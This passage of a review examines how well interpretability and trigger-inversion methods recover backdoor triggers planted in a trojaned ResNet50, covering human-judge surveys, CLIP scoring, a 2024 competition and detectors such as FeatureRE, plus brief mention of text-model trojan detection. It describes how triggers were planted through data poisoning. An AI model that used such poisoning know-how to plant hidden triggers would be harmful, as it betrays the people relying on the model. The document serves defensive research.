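| Sandwich | 12 | 10 | 11 | 29 | 25 | 3 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
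| Donut | 13 | 7 | 17 | 17 | 4 | 6 | 61 | 86 | 45 | 45 |
| **Natural objects** | 9 | 7 | 11 | 33 | 45 | 25 | 80 | 71 | 77 | 81 |
| **All twelve** | 18 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 37 | 30 | 47 | 42 | 39 | 49 |

No method led a majority of judges to any of the four styles. For each of the eight other triggers, at least one method did, and the best method's success rate ranged from 69% (strawberry) to 100% (sandwich). Across the nine single methods, judges picked the right style 14% of the time, hardly better than chance, compared with 33% for patches and 40% for natural objects.

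The strength of a trojan doesn't explain this. If stronger trojans were easier to recover, the styles should have done well, because they fooled the network as reliably as the patches and more than twice as often as the natural objects. The fork, the weakest trojan, reached 98% with RFLA. Casper and his co-authors don't explain the styles' poor results and say only that styles are a challenging benchmark for future work.

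The comparison between patches and natural objects is harder to interpret. Judges chose among words for one and among pictures for the other. The natural objects were mostly food, and ImageNet has classes for bagels, cheeseburgers and Granny Smith apples. An image generator trained on ImageNet has therefore been trained to produce images similar to three of the four triggers, and SNAFUE's pool of photographs contains many similar images too. The methods that depend on a generator did best on natural objects, averaging between 71% and 80%, while the other six averaged 45% or less. The generator-based methods' advantage might shrink for objects that look nothing like an ImageNet class.

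Class-universal patches were harder to recover than universal ones. Averaged over the nine methods, judges recognised the universal patches (the smiley and the clownfish) 43% of the time and the class-universal patches (the green star and the strawberry) 24% of the time. This difference is only suggestive because each group had two triggers, and one result goes against the expected pattern. Feature visualisation should have had trouble finding the star without a wallet, yet 73% of judges picked it from the target-output CPPN pictures. The network may have learned to associate the star with orangutans to some extent even without a wallet, although the researchers had included correctly labelled images with stars to prevent that.

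### Results by method

RFLA had the highest average success rate of any single method, 47%, followed by RFLA-Gen at 42%, SNAFUE at 39% and the target-output CPPN visualisations at 37%. RFLA's results varied widely between trojans. It led a majority of judges to the right answer for six trojans, and for two of those the rate was 98% or 99%. For the other six, the rate never exceeded 37%.

TABOR and the two Fourier versions showed no convincing success. Both Fourier versions averaged 12%, which is what guessing would give. TABOR averaged 18%, but only 14% without the style triggers. Casper and his co-authors report that TABOR had already struggled with larger and more complex triggers in the original work.

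Casper and his co-authors conclude that visualising inner neurons was less effective than visualising the target output. This rests on the CPPN versions, where the average was 37% for the output and 24% for inner neurons. The smiley dropped from 97% with the output to 31% with inner neurons, the star from 73% to 19% and the fork from 83% to 39%. With the Fourier representation the two averages were identical, but neither version worked, so that comparison is little help in deciding which neurons to visualise. The researchers give two probable reasons for the gap. A network usually recognises a feature through a pattern of activity across many neurons, so the feature may not show up in any single neuron, and several of the ten neurons will have had little to do with the trigger and produced distracting pictures.

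The image representation mattered at least as much. Switching from Fourier to CPPN, with the same network, target outputs and software library, raised the average from 12% to 37%. The CPPN tends to produce smooth curves and clean regions, which seems to have suited bold shapes such as a smiley face but did not help with the styles, where the average was 6%.

The adversarial patch method was the only single method to exceed 25% on all four patches. It doesn't depend on a generator or candidate pool, so it could approximate a flat green star (63%) about as well as a clownfish (54%). On natural objects, it succeeded with the fork (90%) but failed completely on three others.

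RFLA and RFLA-Gen use the same kind of generator and very similar objectives, but they often succeeded on different triggers. RFLA scored 98% on the fork and RFLA-Gen 1%. The scores were 93% and 10% for the clownfish, and 10% and 69% for the strawberry. The strawberry is an ImageNet class, so the intact generator could draw one, but the search still didn't find it. Nobody has explained these reversals, and a developer who had run only one method would not have known which triggers it missed.

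SNAFUE did well on natural objects, for which its pool held suitable photographs, but averaged 29% on patches. Missing images explain only part of this difficulty, because SNAFUE found just two of the four true patch triggers even when they were in its pool. That is still far better than chance, since ten images picked at random from about 265,000 would include a given image roughly once in 26,500 attempts.

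Casper and his collaborators developed the top three methods, RFLA and two variants of it. RFLA came from their earlier work, and they developed the variants because it had done best among the existing methods on the same twelve trojans. Neither variant improved on RFLA's average. The feature visualisations came from ready-made code whose optimiser sometimes failed, so some of the gap between the two groups could reflect how much care each method received. In his MIT thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper concludes that the most useful techniques exploit models' internal representations. The CPPN visualisations of the target output make no use of these representations beyond following the network's derivatives, yet they came within two points of SNAFUE.

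Judges who saw all nine methods' pictures together were right 49% of the time, the highest average in the experiment. Casper and his co-authors say the lead over RFLA is not statistically significant. They still recommend using several tools at once, because each has a different prior and it is hard to predict which will work for a given fault.

The individual rows support that advice, although the combined survey did not beat the best single method for any trojan. An investigator who knew the best method for each trojan would average 72%, well above the combined survey. The strawberry dropped from 69% with RFLA-Gen alone to 35% with all the methods combined, and the donut from 86% to 45%, presumably because misleading pictures outnumbered the useful ones. But an investigator searching for an unknown fault can't know which method to trust, and picking one of the nine at random would average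 29%, so combining them is a considerable improvement.

### What luck can and cannot explain

Each entry in the table is a share of about 100 people, so some of the variation comes from who happened to take the survey. If the true rate is p and n people answer, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 people, the standard error of a proportion p is 3.3 percentage points when p is 12.5% and peaks at 5 points when p is 50%. Excluding people who failed the attention check would make it slightly larger.

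If a method's pictures were useless and every judge picked one of the eight options at random, a recognition rate of 19% or more would occur about 4% of the time. A single score of 19% would therefore pass the usual 5% significance test. But the table has 120 entries, from twelve trojans and ten surveys. If every judge had guessed, about five entries would have reached 19%, and the highest would probably have been 21% or 22%. Keeping the chance of even one false success in the table below 5% requires a threshold of 26%.

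In the actual table, 58 entries reach 19% and 51 reach 26%. Random guessing can't account for most of them. But nine of the 51 are for style triggers, including jellybeans (45% with TABOR) and elephant skin (43% with RFLA-Gen). At face value, these would count as partial successes.

There is a reason to doubt the low scores. Fourteen of the 120 entries are at 2% or below, which random guessing would almost never produce. It would give about 0.02 such entries, or one in every 45 experiments of this size. Ten of the fourteen are for styles. No judge picked jellybeans after seeing the pictures from SNAFUE or RFLA-Gen. People who find a set of pictures meaningless evidently look for the option closest in colour or texture rather than choosing at random, and since they all see the same pictures, many settle on the same option.

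A high recognition rate for a single trojan may be a coincidence. Suppose a method produces ten pictures of reddish noise, and one of the eight options is red. If half of the judges choose the red option, the recognition rate is 50% when that option is the trigger and close to zero when it isn't. Over many trojans the average would still be about 12.5%, but single entries would vary far more than the standard error suggests. The style entries look much like this, with an average of 14% and a range from 0% to 45%. Testing more trojans, or using several different sets of options for each, would help, but surveying 10,000 people instead of 100 would only measure the same coincidence more precisely.

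Casper and his co-authors are similarly cautious about TABOR, whose pictures they describe as essentially random noise. They suspect that for some styles the noise happened to look more like the correct option than like the others. Jellybeans are a plausible example, since a close-up of them looks like small coloured blobs. TABOR had the highest average of any method on style triggers, the hardest kind, but that 27% may well depend on which options happened to be on the answer list.

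The combined survey is a further check, because its judges saw the TABOR and RFLA-Gen pictures along with all the others. They scored 12% for the jaguar, 4% for elephant skin and 7% each for jellybeans and wood grain. Some loss is expected when good pictures are mixed with bad ones, but elephant skin lost nine tenths of its best score, while the strawberry, which also depended on a couple of methods, lost about half. It seems that nothing in the pictures pointed to any of the styles clearly enough for judges to identify it reliably once the other pictures were mixed in.

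High scores for patches and natural objects are much harder to attribute to the answer list. A coincidence of colour could draw many judges to one option, but it is unlikely to explain why 99% chose "sandwich" over pizza, omelette, nachos and four other dishes, or why three different methods all exceeded 95% on that question. Intermediate scores are ambiguous. TABOR's 47% for the strawberry could reflect a partial reconstruction or another chance resemblance.

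It is tempting to correct the averages for guessing. If a share k of judges recognise the trigger and the rest choose evenly among eight options, the recognition rate r is k + (1 − k)/8, which gives

k = (r − 0.125) / 0.875

For the combined survey's 49%, k is about 42%. The formula assumes even guessing, which the low scores rule out, so this is only a rough indication that true recognition was somewhat lower than 49%.

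The ranking of methods is also less certain than it appears. RFLA beat RFLA-Gen by six points on average, but a different set of twelve trojans could easily have reversed the order. The difference between the two ranged from 97 points in RFLA's favour (the fork) to 59 points in RFLA-Gen's (the strawberry). If the trojans are treated as a sample of the faults someone might want to find, the standard error of the average difference is about 13 points. The six-point lead looks meaningful only if the standard error counts just the variation from surveying 100 people. The gap between the leading methods and the Fourier visualisations is more dependable, since it was large on most of the patches and natural objects.

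### Replacing the judges with CLIP

Surveying 1,000 people is expensive, so the researchers tried to automate the judging with CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP is meant to give similar embeddings to images and text with similar content. For each question, the program computed the cosine similarity sᵢ between a synthesised picture and each of the eight options, then converted the similarities into confidences that add up to 1:

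confidence in option i = exp(c·sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(c·sⱼ)

where c is a fixed constant that controls how sharply CLIP favours the closest option. The options were images for patches and styles and words for natural objects, as in the surveys. For most methods the score was CLIP's confidence in the true trigger, averaged over the ten pictures. The inner-neuron methods make each picture for a different neuron, so for those the researchers used only the picture that CLIP classified most confidently.

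People recognised the triggers better than CLIP did. CLIP's average score for a method ranged from 6% to 21%, whereas the recognition rates of human judges ranged from 12% to 47%. Over all nine methods CLIP averaged 13%, about what it would get by spreading its confidence evenly. It had isolated successes, scoring up to 95% on the sandwich and 90% on the clownfish. But its score never exceeded 15% on the smiley or 5% on the fork, which up to 98% of people had recognised. Anyone relying on CLIP would have concluded that no method had recovered the smiley or the fork.

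Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A person sees ten pictures together and can answer from a single clear one. If CLIP assigns the right option a probability of 100% for one picture and 0% for the other nine, its average is 10%. Scoring every method by its best picture would remove that disadvantage, but it would also give credit for chance resemblances. Casper and colleagues concluded that human trials remained the best standard until automated judges improved. CLIP was released in 2021, and its poor results are weak evidence of how well a more recent vision model would do the same job.

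### Saliency maps on the same patches

The researchers tested sixteen saliency methods on 100 images with patch triggers, using two networks, the ResNet50 and an older design called VGG19, both trojaned with the same patches. Some methods use the network's derivatives, while others alter parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. Each produces a map with a value between −1 and 1 for every pixel. The researchers computed the correlation between this map and a true map that had a 1 wherever the patch was and a 0 elsewhere. A perfect map would score 1, and one unrelated to the patch about 0.

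Occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, and five other methods (plain saliency, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling) did modestly better than the edge detector on average. In the earlier draft by Casper and colleagues, the runner-up was a different method, GradientSHAP, so the order below first place doesn't seem very stable. Occlusion has known weaknesses with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several, and the test used patches of a single size.

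Casper and his co-authors conclude from the two experiments that feature synthesis does "more with less", because it has no access to the trigger and can still lead people to it. But the results are not on the same scale. The saliency test scored the position of highlighted pixels and involved no human judges, and a blurry map with a poor correlation might still draw a person's eye to a smiley in the corner of a photograph. The test does show that most of these maps do not reliably indicate what caused a wrong answer, even when the cause is plainly visible in the image.

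## The open competition of 2024

The 49% average from the combined 2023 survey became the score to beat in an open competition. The competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024 as part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and used the same trojaned ResNet50. The organisers' report features four new methods, and a fifth entrant used SNAFUE.

### The two challenges

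The organisers' web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, gives the rules. The main challenge was to beat 49% on the twelve known trojans with a new method. For each trojan, entrants submitted ten machine-generated pictures or captions and the code that produced them. The organisers checked the code, rejected anything made entirely with someone else's software, and showed the submissions to 100 contractors in the same kind of eight-option survey as before. The best entry won $4,000.

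The twelve triggers were already public. Entrants' code had to reproduce their pictures, so they couldn't just draw a smiley, but they could try many settings and keep the ones whose output looked most like one. The published rules didn't forbid this. A high score therefore shows that a method can produce recognisable pictures of a trigger, but not that it would do so for someone who didn't already know the trigger.

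In the other challenge, entrants had to name the triggers of the four secret natural-object trojans "by any means necessary". They had no list of options, so this was harder than the survey and closer to real debugging, but they did know the target classes and that each trigger was an everyday object. They could make one guess per trojan, with code and a short explanation of how they had reached it. Everyone who guessed a trigger correctly shared $1,000.

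### How the four new methods work

Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow entered Prototype Generation, a feature visualisation method that optimises a whole image for the target output by adjusting its pixels directly. To suppress noise, it uses only random transformations, such as rotations, and a light penalty on fine detail. They chose this weak prior deliberately, accepting less recognisable pictures, because a strong prior can make a picture look sensible even when it misrepresents what the network has learned.

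Tagade and Rumbelow made two design choices with trojans in mind. Their method generates images in batches and rewards differences among them, so that one image might show a smiley while the others show bullfrogs. It also maximises a cosine similarity instead of the usual output value, so the score depends on the direction of the network's response and not its size. They had found that maximising the output favoured the strong natural features of the class and hid subtler ones such as trojans. They acknowledge in the competition report by Casper and colleagues that the problem persisted. They expect that capturing trojans reliably would take larger batches and careful tuning, which could make the method hard to use at scale.

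TextCAVs, entered by Angus Nicolson of Oxford, produces words instead of pictures. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a network's activations that stands for a concept such as "stripes". Researchers usually find one by collecting photographs of the concept. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) instead derives it from CLIP's text embedding of the concept's name.

CLIP and the classifier represent the same photograph with different lists of numbers, so the method first learns to translate between them. Let c(x) be CLIP's embedding of a photograph x, and a(x) the classifier's penultimate-layer activations. Training fits two linear maps, h and q, to minimise

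‖h(c(x)) − a(x)‖² + ‖q(a(x)) − c(x)‖²

plus a penalty whenever translating there and back fails to return the original numbers. Text enters the training only through this penalty, because a phrase has a CLIP embedding but no activations in an image classifier. To test the word "spoon", the program computes its vector v = h(c("spoon")) and then

sensitivity = w · v

where w is the list of weights that connect the penultimate layer to the class output. These weights are the same for every image, so once h exists, the program can test another word without any photographs and at almost no cost.

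The words that score highest usually describe the class itself. When Nicolson and his co-authors applied TextCAVs to an ordinary ResNet50, the top words for "bullfrog" were nearly all names for frogs, toads and turtles, and those for "bucket" included diaper pails and laundry baskets. For the competition, Nicolson asked a language model for words related to each ImageNet class, measured the sensitivity of both the trojaned network and a clean pretrained one to each word, and ranked the words by the difference. Suppose "grass" scores 8 for "lawn mower" in both networks, while "spoon" scores 3 in the trojaned network and 0.5 in the clean one. The difference is 0 for "grass" and 2.5 for "spoon", so "spoon" ranks higher. The automatic version can only find a trigger if the list has a word for it, but users can add their own guesses and test them immediately.

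FEUD, short for "feature embeddings using diffusion", came from Hayden Moore, David Shriver and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. It has three stages:

1. An optimiser makes an adversarial patch that pushes photographs towards the target class. Extra terms penalise speckle, low contrast and resemblance to the target class.
2. A captioning program built on CLIP describes the patch in words.
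3. A diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into realistic pictures step by step, redraws the patch with the caption as a guide.

According to the code's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' index page *feud*, the user supplies five typical pictures of the target class for the resemblance penalty. The patch measures 64 by 64 pixels by default, the same as the planted smiley, a convenient match that someone investigating an unknown trigger couldn't count on.

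The redrawing stage can mislead, because a diffusion model makes its input look more like a natural image whether or not the patch captured anything of the trigger. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) raise this objection to generative priors in general in *VITAL*, arguing that a viewer can't tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

RFLA-Gen2, from Jieun Yun and colleagues, builds on the 2023 method RFLA-Gen. It again fine-tunes BigGAN to produce adversarial patches, with a penalty for resembling the target class, but adds a comparison of the trojaned network's predictions with those of a clean one. Yun's team reasoned that a trojan can spread to classes that look like the trigger. For example, a network trained to label images of clownfish as "albatross" might also mislabel some photographs from ImageNet's anemone fish class, which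 shows clownfish. If the trojaned network confuses a class with the target and the clean one doesn't, that class is a clue to what the trigger looks like. For natural-object trojans, the team checked whether the trojaned network assigned a generated patch to one of these confused classes. They also ranked patches by how confidently the network misclassified images containing them, and could pick the best from several training runs.

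Only TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 compare the trojaned network with a clean one. None of the nine methods in the 2023 experiment did this. A clean network was easy to obtain because the trojaned one began as a standard pretrained ResNet50. A company that receives a fine-tuned version of a public model might be able to make the same comparison. A developer whose own training data contain a misleading pattern has no such clean network, because a second network trained on the same data would probably learn the same pattern, and the subtraction would cancel it out.

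### What the judges recognised

RFLA-Gen2 won the main challenge with a new record, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. It was the only one of the four to beat 49%. In 2026, Reese and colleagues published FEUD's recognition rates for all twelve trojans. These average 45%, so TextCAVs and Prototype Generation can't have done better than that. RFLA did slightly better than FEUD in 2023, with 47%. According to Casper and colleagues, each of the four methods, including the winner, did worse than each of the others on at least one measure.

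FEUD's captions describe what the method found for each trigger. The table paraphrases the captions and gives the share of judges who chose the right option after seeing the redrawn pictures.

| Trigger | Target class | FEUD's caption, in brief | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | Yellow object with a face | 82% |
| Clownfish | Albatross | Clownfish in water | 92% |
| Green star | Orangutan | Green star-shaped object | 45% |
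| Strawberry | Goose | Fruit with a bite missing | 17% |
| Jaguar style | Vizsla | Dog in the grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant-skin style | Ice cream | Plate of food with bananas | 5% |
| Jellybean style | Ruler | Dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
| Wood-grain style | Capuchin | Birds on a tree branch | 5% |
| Fork | Cicada | Fork on a plate | 85% |
| Apple | Bucket | Hands holding a blue and green object | 3% |
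| Sandwich | Cellphone | Hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Donut | Spoonbill | Three donuts in a bag | 76% |

For the smiley, the caption was "there is a yellow object with a face on it", which nearly describes the trigger. It doesn't mention frogs, so the search had found the planted feature and not the target class. For the jaguar style, FEUD returned a dog standing in the grass, which resembles the target class, vizsla, a breed of dog, even though the search penalised resemblance to the target. Nothing in that caption suggests a jaguar's coat, and judges did no better than chance. The jellybean caption fits neither the trigger nor the target. A user who didn't know the answers would have had no obvious reason to trust the caption about a yellow face more than the one about a dog with a cake.

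The captions were sometimes better clues than the redrawn images. The caption for the green star gave the answer outright, but fewer than half of the judges picked the star from the images. An investigator who has both should read the caption too.

FEUD begins with much the same search as the adversarial patch method, so comparing it with that method's 2023 results roughly shows the effect of its other changes. The average rose from 30% to 45%. The sandwich rose from 3% to 88%, the donut from 6% to 76% and the smiley from 26% to 82%, but the strawberry fell from 49% to 17% and the star from 63% to 45%. The apple stayed near zero. Captioning and redrawing probably account for part of the gain, although FEUD also added penalties to the search itself.

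FEUD struggled with style triggers, averaging 12.5%, exactly the rate expected from guessing. It averaged 59% on patches and 63% on natural objects. These rates only partly fit the explanation from Reese and his co-authors, who write that FEUD struggled with triggers other than patches because its developers had designed it mainly for patches.

### Guessing the secret triggers

The hidden triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Entrants named 15 of a possible 20 correctly.

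| | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger success rate | 24.2% | 32.2% | 17.6% | 40.0% |
| **True trigger** | **Spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | **Potted plant** |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket (wrong) | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree (wrong) |
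| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel (wrong) | White dog (wrong) | Boxing gloves (wrong) |

These four trojans were weaker than the four known natural-object ones, with an average trigger success rate of 28.5% compared with 37%, but entrants still found them. Four of the five entrants identified the chair, the weakest trigger of all, while only three identified the potted plant, the strongest of these four.

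Since nobody outside the organising team knew the answers, the competition is better evidence than the survey that such methods can help with an unknown fault. It's less clear that feature synthesis was responsible. The two perfect scores went to the two methods that used a clean network, and one of these, TextCAVs, doesn't construct an image at all. Two of RFLA-Gen2's answers, "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", are names of ImageNet classes, as would be expected from comparing which classes each network confuses. That comparison could work without any synthetic patches, because the trojaned network should label some ordinary photographs of spoons "lawn mower" when the clean one doesn't. FEUD and Prototype Generation provide clearer evidence for synthesis, assuming that their developers relied on the pictures, because they led to six correct guesses out of eight without a clean network for comparison.

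SNAFUE's result shows how much a list of options can help. In the 2023 survey, judges who had a list recognised the known natural objects from its pictures 77% of the time. Hieu Minh Nguyen, who used SNAFUE in the competition, had to name the triggers without a list and got one of four. His guesses of a barrel for "drum" and boxing gloves for "punching bag" seem to describe the target class or things found near it. One person's four guesses can't settle how good the method is, and someone else might have read the pictures differently. Prototype Generation had the lowest survey score of the four featured methods, but its developers guessed three triggers correctly. They knew their own pictures well, whereas the contractors in the survey were seeing them for the first time.

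All four secret triggers were natural objects. The guesses therefore provide no evidence about styles, and none about patches either.

### Whether patches and natural objects are now discoverable

The organisers conclude that "patch and natural-feature trojans are discoverable", while style trojans "remain elusive". They base this on both rounds of surveys combined, in which at least one method helped people recognise each patch and natural-object trigger. By that standard the claim already held in 2023, when the best method for each of the eight triggers averaged 89%. But identifying the best method for each trigger requires the correct answers, which a user searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

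Averages that don't depend on such a choice are lower. A method picked at random from the nine would average 37% on the eight triggers. RFLA alone averaged 65% and FEUD 61%. Judges who saw the output of all nine methods averaged 70%, and a majority of them chose the right answer for six of the eight triggers. "Usually discoverable" would be a fair description for somebody who knows the target class, runs every available tool and looks at all the output.

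A user who can't tell which picture to trust can test the candidates. If the guess is "spoon", they could collect 100 photographs of spoons and count how many the network classifies as lawn mowers. The trojan's success rate implies about 24, while a clean network should produce almost none. Wrong guesses then do little harm as long as one is right. Testing works less well when nobody can name what the picture shows, or when the trigger needs a particular source class. For instance, someone who pasted a green star onto random photographs might never try a wallet. A true feature of the target class can also pass the test, since boxing gloves might well raise the "punching bag" output in a clean network too.

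Agreement among methods can also guide someone who doesn't know the answer. Taking the majority guess of the five entrants would have identified all four secret triggers, with majorities of five, three, four and three, and no two entrants made the same wrong guess. Four trojans are a small sample, but they make the organisers' claim fairly convincing for natural objects. For patches, the claim rests on the surveys, where the people who developed and tuned the methods already knew the triggers.

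### Later use of the network and the test

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a newer feature visualisation method on these trojans, or an automated interpretability agent (an AI system that runs its own experiments on a network). The 2026 final report by Reese and colleagues discusses the network only to describe FEUD's competition entry. RFLA-Gen2's record therefore seems to stand because no one has tried newer methods.

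Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, reused the design's recipe for patch trojans, with 400 poisoned images per patch, to create their own test networks. They used these to score saliency maps, not synthesised images. Their tool removes the network connections that matter least for a given photograph before a saliency method runs. Their score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the patch ranks above one outside it. Across ten saliency methods, the tool raised the average AUC from 91.0% to 96.6%. Without the tool, occlusion came eighth of the ten, although it had been the most consistent method in the 2023 test, which used correlation. The ranking of saliency methods evidently depends in part on how researchers score the maps and set up the test.

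Nicolson and colleagues also tested TextCAVs on a different planted fault. From a training set of chest X-rays, they removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. A network trained on the remaining images could use the devices as a shortcut for the diagnosis. Of the 50 sentences to which its "collapsed lung" output was most sensitive, 44 referred to devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full set. The first network's top five sentences all mentioned devices, even without subtracting a clean network's scores. The average AUC across the five labels fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81. This fault is closer to a naturally occurring one than a trigger that makes a network label images containing a fork as "cicada".

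Newer feature visualisation methods have mostly been designed to produce more understandable images of ordinary networks. The method of Görgün and colleagues matches the image's internal activations to those of real photographs from the class, instead of maximising the output. They tested it on five standard ImageNet networks and report clearer images than earlier methods. It might do worse on a trojan. If the reference photographs for "bullfrog" are clean, matching them would steer the search away from the smiley trigger. If they come from the poisoned training set, an investigator could find the smileys just by looking through them.

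Security researchers have continued to use diffusion models to recover triggers. *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion* (Mirzaei, 2025) uses the suspect classifier to guide the generator from the start, whereas FEUD optimises a patch first and redraws it afterwards. DISTIL aims to narrow the search without assuming much about how the trigger looks, and so to avoid patterns that fool the model but are not the inserted trigger.

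Work on automated explanation has also used other sources of ground truth. *DEXTER* (2025) combines a diffusion model with written explanations, and its evaluation included 30 classes from Salient ImageNet, a dataset that labels the features a network uses for a class as part of the object or as spurious. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to describe what neurons respond to, compares its descriptions with DEXTER's on six classes from the same dataset. These labels cover flaws that a network learned without anyone inserting them, but they depend on annotators' interpretation of each feature, whereas an experimenter who inserts a trigger, such as a spoon, knows what it is. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies the directions in a network's activations that represent inserted triggers. Its method requires knowing the trigger in advance, and the paper leaves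 automatic discovery of unknown triggers to future work.

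## Detection tests scored by machine

Security researchers usually test trigger inversion without having people look at the reconstructed triggers. They train some clean models and some with trojans, run the method on each, and count how often it correctly tells which kind it was given. A method can therefore succeed even if its reconstructions mean nothing to a person. This makes the tests a useful complement to the surveys, in which no method helped a majority of judges identify a style trigger.

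The method isn't given the target class in these tests, so it has to consider every label. It must also avoid flagging clean models as trojaned, which wasn't a risk in the 2023 experiment because its only network was known to contain trojans. The tests are easier in other ways, because many of the models are small, with ten classes instead of 1,000, and most contain a single trojan that works on any image.

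### How researchers score a verdict

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of models that the method classifies correctly. If half of the models are clean, a method that labels every model clean scores 50%, so a useful method must score higher.

Many detectors output a probability that the model contains a trojan instead of a yes or no. TrojAI, the IARPA programme that Reese and colleagues describe, at first ranked its teams by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a detector assigned to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. In an image round of August 2020, the team from Indiana University Bloomington scored 6.19, which can only come from confident wrong predictions. Its detector still did better than chance at ranking models, placing a trojaned model above a clean one 71% of the time. Teams put a lot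 of effort into adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, for instance by keeping them away from 0 and 1. The programme eventually switched to the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

None of these scores measures whether the reconstruction looks like the trigger. PICCOLO, which came first in two TrojAI rounds on text models, finds words that probably belong to the trigger, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It isn't designed to reconstruct the exact trigger, but it reached an AUC of about 0.9.

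Some studies measure resemblance separately. BAIT, a TrojAI method for language models, reconstructs the text that a trojan makes the model produce, and was scored on how closely its wording matched the true text. Pictures are harder to compare automatically, because a perfect smiley in the wrong corner would share almost no pixels with the original, even though a person would recognise it.

### FeatureRE: a limit on the model's features

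*Neural Cleanse*, TABOR and most of their successors look for one mask and one pattern that work on every photograph. A photo filter doesn't fit that description, because it changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the pixel's original colour. Wang and colleagues' 2022 method, FeatureRE, searches for a transformation instead, by adjusting the weights of a neural network that alters photographs.

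A network like this can make almost any change, including adding the target class to the photograph, so the search needs a strong restriction. Limiting the number of altered pixels would rule out filters, so Wang and colleagues looked for a restriction inside the model under study. They reasoned that a universal trigger has to work in any photograph. The activations that represent the trigger should therefore have about the same values in every image that contains it, and they should determine the output regardless of the others.

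The researchers trained networks with six kinds of trojan and selected the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to each trojan. Most images with the trigger produced similar values in these neurons, while clean images did not.

FeatureRE turns the observation into an optimisation problem. Let A be the part of the model that runs from the image to the last convolutional layer, and B the part that runs from there to the output. For a clean photograph x, the activations at that layer are a = A(x). The search solves

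minimise over F and m: L(B((1 − m)a + mt), y)

where F is the network that alters photographs, m is a mask over activations, L is the loss and y is the target class. The values t are the average of mA(F(x)) over the clean photographs, so they come from images that F has altered. This is the formula from *Neural Cleanse* applied to activations instead of pixels. If the layer had 1,000 activations and the mask selected 50, the search would have to find 50 values that produce the target class whatever the other 950 are.

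The altered photograph F(x) must stay close to x, the selected activations must vary little from one altered photograph to the next, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the activations. The paper uses the term "hyperplane" for the set of activation patterns in which the selected entries are fixed and the others can vary freely.

FeatureRE flags a label if setting the selected activations to t sends more than 80% of clean photographs to that label. The program makes this substitution inside the model and does not test the altered photographs. It can therefore flag a model even if the accompanying picture is useless to a person. Wang and colleagues show reconstructions for nine photographs and three attacks, including a photo filter, but they claim a close match with the real trojan for the features, not the images.

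The method needs about ten clean photographs per class, and its accuracy drops noticeably with fewer. It took about nine minutes per model for a ten-class network and about two and a half hours for a 200-class network.

### Accuracy by kind of trigger

The main comparison used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Each kind of trigger had 20 trojaned and 20 clean ResNet18 networks, so random guessing would score 50%.

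The patch was a 3-by-3-pixel yellow square in the top left corner. The filter was Nashville, one of Instagram's colour filters. A third attack, WaNet, bends the image slightly, and the fourth, input-aware, uses a generator to make a different pattern for every image. The patch and filter attacks poisoned 5% of the training images, while the other two also require control over how the model trains.

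| Method | Patch | Photo filter | Warping | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | about 90% | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 50% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepInspect | 95% | 60% | 73% | 55% |
| ABS | 95% | 83% | 78% | 58% |
| FeatureRE | 98% | 93% | 93% | 95% |

TABOR's patch figure is estimated from its average over the whole comparison. FeatureRE averaged 94% on the three triggers other than the patch. Its average over the full comparison was 93%, which also includes the patch and two smaller warping tests, one on handwritten digits and one on traffic signs. It scored 90% on each of those two tests.

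The first two columns give the best-controlled comparison between kinds of trigger, since the architecture, photographs and poisoning rate were the same. K-Arm, a faster relative of *Neural Cleanse*, identified all 20 networks with a patch and none of the 20 with a filter. It also raised no false alarms, so it scored 50% on the filter test by labelling every model clean. TABOR's 53% is 21 correct verdicts out of 40, one more than expected from random guessing.

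Each test used 40 models, so an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. FeatureRE classified two fewer models correctly on filters than on patches, which could easily be luck. On filters, it classified 16 more models correctly than TABOR, a difference too large to be likely by chance.

ABS is the exception among the older methods, detecting 13 of the 20 networks with a filter, compared with six for DeepInspect. Yingqi Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2019, along with the filter attack that the comparison used. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find any that push the output towards one label, then optimises an input that activates them. Reese and colleagues consider this more precise than optimising the input alone, but computationally demanding for large models. The FeatureRE paper groups ABS with methods that assume a fixed pattern of pixels, which seems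 inconsistent with its results on filters. Photo filters were evidently detectable to some degree before 2022, at least by a method that examined the network's neurons.

Wang and colleagues also tested FeatureRE on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, with images of 224 by 224 pixels. They used five trojaned and five clean models per attack. FeatureRE detected all five models with patch triggers and four of the five with filter triggers, and it flagged no clean models. On five other attacks, its accuracy was between 80% and 100%. The method therefore still seems to work on larger images, although ten models per attack are too few to conclude much more.

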